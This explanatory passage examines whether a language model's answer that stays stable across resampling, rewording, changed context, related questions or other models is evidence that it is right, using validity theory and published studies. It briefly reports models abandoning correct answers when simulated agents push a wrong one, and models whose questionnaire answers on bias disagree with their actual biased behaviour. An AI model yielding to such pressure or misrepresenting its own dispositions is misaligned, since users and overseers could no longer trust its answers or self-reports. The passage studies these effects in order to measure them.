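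In its faster mode, Gemini gave identical answers on 96% of its attempts at these charts, but only 43% of all its answers were correct. It read the right-facing chart well, but its accuracy was 11% on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward-facing one and zero on the upward-facing one. When it was wrong, it usually answered that the letter faced right. Claude in its faster mode was 100% consistent, but it got every letter on the upward-facing chart wrong, mostly by answering that the letter faced down.

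The 43% is higher than Gemini's accuracy on the uniform charts, the only ones on which Wasif and colleagues measured consistency, because it includes two mixed charts on which Gemini did better. Gemini's simple average accuracy over the four uniform charts is between 25% and 28%, about what a model would get by giving the same direction every time.

All 61 answers came from one response to one image, so they were far less independent than answers given in fresh contexts. The researchers did not always record the exact model versions, and later versions may read the charts correctly. But unlike a paraphrase check, the design varies the fact itself, and comparing the four charts shows that Gemini's answers hardly depended on which way the letters pointed.

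### How strong the evidence is

The table uses the odds formula to put published results from different studies on a common scale. It divides the odds of a right answer among stable answers by the odds among all answers, which gives the factor by which stability should raise a user's odds. For Ding, a stable answer is one with at least 80% agreement. The figures for the two newest Claude models come from a smaller test in the same paper, with 48 questions and ten samples per question.

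| Model | Questions | What varied | All answers right | Stable answers right | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Financial | Wording, format and added text | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | Random sampling | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | Random sampling | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | GPQA | Random sampling | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
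| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPQA | Random sampling | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | GPQA | Random sampling | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

Every factor is above 1, so stability is evidence of correctness, though weak evidence. A user who was 70% confident in an answer before checking its stability should be between 74% and 84% confident afterward, depending on which of these factors applies. That is a wide range for models from only two developers, although chance may explain part of the gap between the two Claude models tested on 48 questions.

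Only the first row involves rewording. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, paraphrasing was no more informative than repeated sampling, so there is little reason to expect much larger factors from a paraphrase check. None of these studies covers a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models are probably right more often, so their stable answers are more accurate, but the results on model size and reasoning suggest that their remaining errors may be harder to detect by checking stability.

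Users who want to rely on stability therefore have to measure the factor for their own model and kind of question. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this on a small labelled sample before using a stability filter in a new field. For an accurate model the sample can't be very small, because it is hard to estimate how often wrong answers are stable when there are few of them. At 91% accuracy, 100 questions yield about nine errors. If 60% of errors are stable, an estimate from nine of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 100 errors, or roughly 1,100 questions with known answers.

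## What evidence of validity adds to a paraphrase check

If an AI system gives the same wrong title for all five wordings of the Rosalía question, the user has to compare the answer with something unlikely to repeat the mistake. Campbell and Fiske offer a way to judge such comparisons by putting reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between "maximally similar methods", and validity is agreement between "maximally different methods". Methods can be more or less independent, so most checks fall somewhere in between. Even a correlation between two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity than an immediate retest, because the halves contain different items.

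The table arranges checks on a model's answer in the same way, from the most similar method to the most different.

| Second measurement | What changes | Errors that can still recur |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Random sampling | Nearly all of the model's mistakes |
| Rewording | Phrasing | Learned falsehoods, habits such as agreeing |
| New format | Option order, labels, language | Learned falsehoods |
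| New context | Text around the question | Learned falsehoods |
| Related question | The fact asked about | A consistent mix-up of two similar things |
| Another model | Weights and some training data | Misconceptions common in both models' training data |
| Outside source | Everything, if the source is independent | Mistakes in the source |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Adding a neutral sentence before a question leaves the question's wording unchanged, so in one respect it changes less than a paraphrase does. An outside source may also be less independent than it looks. If the model learned a wrong title from a music website, checking that website will confirm the mistake.

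Agreement is stronger evidence further down the table, because the two methods can share fewer errors. But disagreement can be harder to interpret there, because a very different method may also be a poor one. If a much weaker model gives another title, the most likely explanation is that the weaker model is wrong.

### How a shared method can imitate agreement

Campbell and Fiske's main tool is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. The researcher measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box, in which an animal must cross a barrier to reach its goal, and with an activity wheel. The correlations between the two devices were as follows.

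| | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Thirst, box | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The two measures of hunger correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the other device's measure of thirst, which is some evidence that both respond to hunger. The two measures of thirst did not pass the same test. Their correlation with each other was 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 correlation between one of them and the other device's measure of hunger.

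When both were measured with the wheel, however, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Animals that ran a lot when hungry also ran a lot when thirsty, so the wheel seems to have measured mostly how much an animal runs in general. Someone who had only the wheel data might have concluded that hunger and thirst are almost the same drive.

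Methods can also overlap without being identical. In an invented matrix that Campbell and Fiske use as an illustration, two measures of one trait correlate 0.57 under methods 1 and 2, and 0.67 under methods 2 and 3. The higher agreement may come from what methods 2 and 3 have in common, because different traits also correlate more under those methods, at 0.3 to 0.4 compared with 0.1 to 0.2 under methods 1 and 2. The important quantity is therefore how far the agreement on one trait exceeds the agreement between different traits.

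A user can apply this idea to a single answer by repeating the same questions with an invented fact. For example, if a model answers "yes" to five wordings of the question whether a certain title belongs to Rosalía's 2019 EP, the user can put an invented title into the same five wordings. If the model answers "yes" again, its agreement on the first title is very weak evidence that the title belongs to the EP. The user doesn't need an answer key for this test, because they know the second title is made up.

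*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a full matrix for language models, with direct, paraphrased and cross-lingual prompts as the methods. In its example, a model interprets a Bengali idiom well when asked in English but fails when asked in Bengali. The matrix would show that the apparent ability depends on English. But all three methods use the same model, so a falsehood it repeats in both languages would still look valid.

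Shared methods also affect comparisons between benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they are supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. For capabilities, rankings from benchmarks of different concepts often correlated as strongly as rankings from benchmarks of the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept.

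For example, the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. The score may therefore depend more on how well a model reasons than on how biased it is. Even benchmarks labeled as measuring the same safety concept often correlated weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation doesn't prove any of them invalid, since two benchmarks may define a vague concept such as safety in different but reasonable ways.

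Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that Campbell and Fiske's rules use observed correlations, which random error weakens, and include no significance tests. The line between trait and method can also be unclear. A tendency to agree with the user is method to someone who wants the title of an EP, but it is the trait to someone studying sycophancy. The line is clearer for factual questions, because the user wants the fact and can treat everything else that affects the answer as method.

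### Questionnaires with stable answers

Researchers who give human questionnaires to language models have tested both reliability and validity. In an early study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), Shu, Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whether they agreed with each of 693 statements from 39 questionnaires. Small changes in format could have large effects. For Falcon-7B, adding one space after a colon in the prompt cut the share of valid answers from 100% to zero.

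Fifteen of the models gave enough valid answers for further tests. Most of them usually kept their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The researchers also negated each statement, which should make a consistent model switch from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Ten of the 15 models did no better than about chance on this test. BLOOMZ-1B1, for example, rarely changed its answer when the options became "true" and "false" instead of "yes" and "no", but it also often kept its answer when the researchers negated the statement. It seems to have given much the same answer regardless of the statement's content. Shu and colleagues concluded that researchers should at least test negated versions before attributing a personality to a model.

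*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. The researchers gave established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They presented each item separately and repeated every test five times with different random seeds.

The researchers also gave the original and reworded questionnaires to 150 people in the United States, to compare the models' stability under rewording with people's. Most models kept their answers about as often as people did. The exceptions were mainly small models on the racism questionnaire, such as the two smallest versions of Gemma 3. Models changed their answers far more often when the answer scale was reversed, although reversing it doesn't change what the options mean. Llama 3.1 8B kept its answer on only 28% of the racism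 items, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% of the sexism items. A tester who had only reworded the items would have missed this problem.

The study then tested whether scores on different questionnaires were related as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism.

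All three correlations have the expected sign, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. With 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three does. The questionnaires also all ask for ratings of blunt statements. If some models are more inclined than others to give the socially approved rating, this alone could make sexism and racism scores rise and fall together.

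The comparison with behaviour used more distant methods:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers compared how well-off the neighbourhoods were.
- For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

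If the questionnaires were valid, models with high scores should also have behaved in more sexist or racist ways. The correlations were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more biased behaviour. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. The researchers suggest that openly offensive statements trigger safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not.

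The behavioural measures used only one task for each trait, and counting words is a rough way to measure sexism. As with the schoolchildren's peer ratings and association tests, poor agreement doesn't show which measure is at fault. Still, anyone who used the questionnaires to predict these kinds of behaviour would have been misled, even though most models passed the rewording test.

Using another language model to rate behaviour can bring back the shared-method problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relied mainly on human ratings of 300 responses because model judges work with text, like the models they rate, so their biases may be correlated. It also used model judges to rate all 2,500 responses, but never let a judge rate models from its own provider.

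Researchers can't look up a model's true level of sexism, a trait that may not exist in the model, so they have to gather indirect evidence from other questionnaires and from behaviour. A user can check a fact such as the title of an EP directly. For most factual questions, then, indirect evidence is useful mainly because it takes less effort than checking the fact, or because the user needs an answer before anyone can check.

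### Changing the context

Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence in front of the question, which changes the context but not the question. For each question, they drew 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measured how far apart the two sets were. A small distance gives a high score. The table compares this score with agreement across paraphrases, averaged over the same 16 models. A higher AUROC means the score better separates right answers from wrong ones, and the gap is the average difference between score and accuracy, in percentage points.

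| Benchmark | AUROC, paraphrases | AUROC, changed context | Gap, paraphrases | Gap, changed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.84 | 0.92 | 16 | 7 |
| FActScore | 0.83 | 0.87 | 25 | 16 |
| HumanEval | 0.78 | 0.85 | 17 | 11 |
| SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 41 | 17 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.63 | 0.72 | 27 | 19 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.55 | 0.60 | 41 | 34 |

Changing the context separated right from wrong answers better on all six benchmarks. On SimpleQA, the gap between the score and accuracy shrank by more than half, but the AUROC improved only slightly. This is probably because the new score was lower overall, which brought it closer to accuracy on a benchmark where the models usually fail but did little more to identify which answers were right.

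The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the two scores are calculated differently. Agreement across paraphrases measures whether individual answers match, while the new score measures whether two sets of answers have the same distribution. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 between two titles in both conditions therefore gets the maximum score. Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern with a simpler distance measure, but that measure also compared the two conditions. A researcher could isolate the effect by applying the same formula to paraphrases.

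Some errors persisted when the context changed. Wu and colleagues averaged each question's results over the 16 models and picked out questions with below-median accuracy but above-median consistency. The high-school statistics questions in MMLU included a sizeable cluster of these. A neutral sentence does not correct a model's misconception about statistics, so this cluster may explain why the AUROC there was still only 0.60.

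### Asking about neighbouring facts

A related question can reveal errors that a model repeats however the original question is worded. For the Rosalía question, the user might ask which songs are on the EP and which label released it, or give the title and ask who recorded it. A model that has only memorised a title may not answer these questions correctly.

*Illusions of Confidence?* turned this idea into a score. Its dataset contains 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring facts that experts checked. The score is the share of runs in which the model answers the main question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four neighbouring questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 80% and 50% of runs. Its score is 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.80. If there is even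 one neighbouring question that the model never answers correctly, its score is zero.

The researchers used the score to predict whether a model would keep a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot study, Qwen3-30B had answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 runs. When the prompt included other agents who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

In the main experiment, four models faced similar pressure on facts they had previously answered correctly every time. On the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour scores, accuracy fell by 11% to 19%, depending on the model. On the 35% with the lowest scores, it fell by 23% to 29%. Repeated sampling could not have revealed this difference, because the repeated answers agreed perfectly for every fact.

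The experiment included only facts that the models already got right, so it doesn't show that neighbouring facts can identify wrong answers. The score also requires the correct answers to both the main question and its neighbours, and a user who has those doesn't need the score to know whether the title is correct. To find out whether neighbouring questions help without an answer key, researchers would have to compare stable right answers with stable wrong ones and measure only how well the model's answers fit together.

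Such a test would probably catch some isolated errors but miss mix-ups. If a model confuses Rosalía's EP with another singer's record, the songs and label it names may all fit that other record, making its answers coherent but wrong. The test could also raise false alarms. Wu and colleagues mention the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to give it in the other. A model could therefore correctly give the title of Rosalía's EP but fail to name Rosalía when given the title.

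### Asking another model

Another model has different weights, so it may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

In the earlier example, 63 stable answers are right and 12 are wrong, so a stable answer is right 84% of the time. Suppose a second model confirms 80% of the right answers and 9.6% of the wrong ones. About 50 right answers and one wrong answer remain, so a confirmed answer is right about 98% of the time. If the second model shared half of the stable errors, six wrong answers would remain and the figure would be only 89%.

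The 9.6% figure may be too optimistic for other pairs of models. Tan and colleagues based it on only one pair, a fairly small model and a larger one from another developer, and the larger model presumably answered many of the questions correctly. The figure also comes from repeated samples of one prompt, so the overlap could be different under paraphrasing.

Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. He compared GPT-4.1's most common answers with those of three Claude models on 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. The expected share in the table accounts for each model's preference for certain letters.

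| Claude model | Questions both models missed | Same wrong answer | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, which had few shared errors to compare.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 9.6%, because they leave out questions that only one model missed. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of the 46 questions, as it did across the benchmark, each Claude model repeated roughly 25% to 45% of GPT-4.1's errors, still well above 9.6%. Part of the difference may come from the format, since two models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer from four options than to produce it without options. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if every sample from both models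 repeated it, whereas Ding used the most common answer.

Faulty answer keys may also inflate the overlap. All four models missed the same six questions and gave the same answer to at least one of them. Ding suggests that such cases could reflect shared misconceptions or flawed questions, so the models' agreement may be evidence that the key is wrong.

Agreement between the models was still informative. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model gave the same answer to 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Of these shared answers, 6 to 10 were wrong, so between 55% and 79% were right. GPT-4.1 alone was right on about 48% of GPQA questions. A second model therefore helped, but a user who treated two matching answers as proof would often have been wrong.

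The eye-chart study has the strongest result for agreement between models. Wasif and colleagues combined the answers of four chat products, each in a faster and a slower mode, and took the most common direction for each letter as the consensus. GPT in its faster mode agreed with the consensus 97.2% of the time and was correct 97.0% of the time. Gemini in its faster mode agreed with it 44.2% of the time and was correct 43.0% of the time. Across all eight combinations of product and mode, the correlation between agreement with the consensus and accuracy was 0.998.

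The correlation of 0.998 mostly shows that the consensus was right about nearly every letter, not that a consensus can replace the answer key. If a consensus matches the key, agreement with it has to match accuracy. Each product's answers also helped form the consensus that Wasif and colleagues compared them with, which makes the match look slightly better than it should. The correlation is also based on only eight data points, all from one simple task that some products performed almost perfectly.

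The consensus on the upward-facing chart was only narrowly correct. GPT read the chart well in both modes and Grok did in its slower mode, but Claude and Gemini mostly failed. Average accuracy was about 50% with the eight combinations of product and mode weighted equally. Without GPT it would have been 34%, and the consensus might well have been wrong. Wasif and colleagues also warn that models with the same bias can agree for the wrong reason. Several of the products tended to answer "right" when guessing, so even their guesses would have supported the correct consensus on the right-facing chart.

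### Grading a sample

The most direct way to find out how often stable answers are right is to grade some of them. A user who often asks about EPs could draw a random sample of such questions, run the paraphrase check on each, and look up whether the answers that pass are right. If 180 of 200 stable answers are right, their estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 86% to 94%.

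This takes far fewer questions than the 1,100 or so needed to estimate precisely how often wrong answers are stable. The simpler estimate is enough for a user who only wants to know how far to trust answers that pass. The longer calculation is useful when the model's accuracy on new questions is likely to differ, because the user can combine the two stability rates with new starting odds.

The 90% applies to stable answers from the same model, checked in the same way, on questions drawn from the same population. Even small differences in these conditions can matter. In Ding's data, three groups of course members tested GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA without asking it to reason first, using different prompts and partly different questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, the groups' error rates were 43%, 39% and 36%. Some of this variation may be chance, but a user who relied on the lowest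 figure could have been too confident.

The way a user reaches the model can matter even more. With the researchers' full instructions, Claude read the eye charts with 98.6% accuracy through the programming interface, but 71.7% in the faster mode of the chat product. Nearly all of the difference came from the upward-facing chart, which Claude read perfectly through the programming interface and almost never correctly in the chat product. The exact version of Claude may also have differed. A rate measured through the programming interface therefore may not apply to someone using the chat product.

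An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 160 of the 200 stable answers are about well-known records, with 152 right, and 40 are about obscure records, with 28 right. The overall rate is 90%, but the rate is 95% for well-known records and 70% for obscure ones. Rosalía is a famous singer, but the EP may be much less famous than her albums, so it isn't obvious which rate applies. The user could grade more questions about minor releases by famous artists, although each narrower category leaves fewer examples to learn from.

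People who supervise very capable models most want to know how often stable answers are right on questions that nobody can grade. They can measure that rate on easier questions and hope it carries over, but there are good reasons to expect a lower rate on the questions nobody can grade. As the earlier example with harder questions showed, lower accuracy alone makes stable answers less trustworthy. The stability rates may also change, because questions that experts can grade, unlike open questions, tend to have settled answers, which often appear in the training data.

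Grading questions at several levels of difficulty would show how the accuracy of stable answers, those that stay the same across paraphrases, changes as questions get harder. If stable answers are right 95% of the time on school questions, 88% on undergraduate questions and 75% on graduate questions, a supervisor should expect less than 75% on research questions, though the trend doesn't show how much less. Expert graders may also share misconceptions with a model that learned from experts' writing. If they wrongly approve 5% of the stable answers, those approvals will raise the estimated accuracy by five percentage points.

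Answers to some hard questions can be graded later, because events settle forecasts, experiments test predictions, and a proof can be easier to check than to find. Supervisors can record a model's stable answers to such questions now and grade them when the results arrive. By then they may be using a newer model, and the questions settled first may be easier than the rest.

For questions that a supervisor still can't grade, contradictions give a lower limit on the number of errors. Suppose the supervisor asks 100 pairs of related questions, and the model's stable answers contradict each other in 12 pairs. If no question appears in more than one pair, at least 12 of the answers must be wrong. The contradictions set no upper limit, because the answers in the other 88 pairs could be consistent and wrong.
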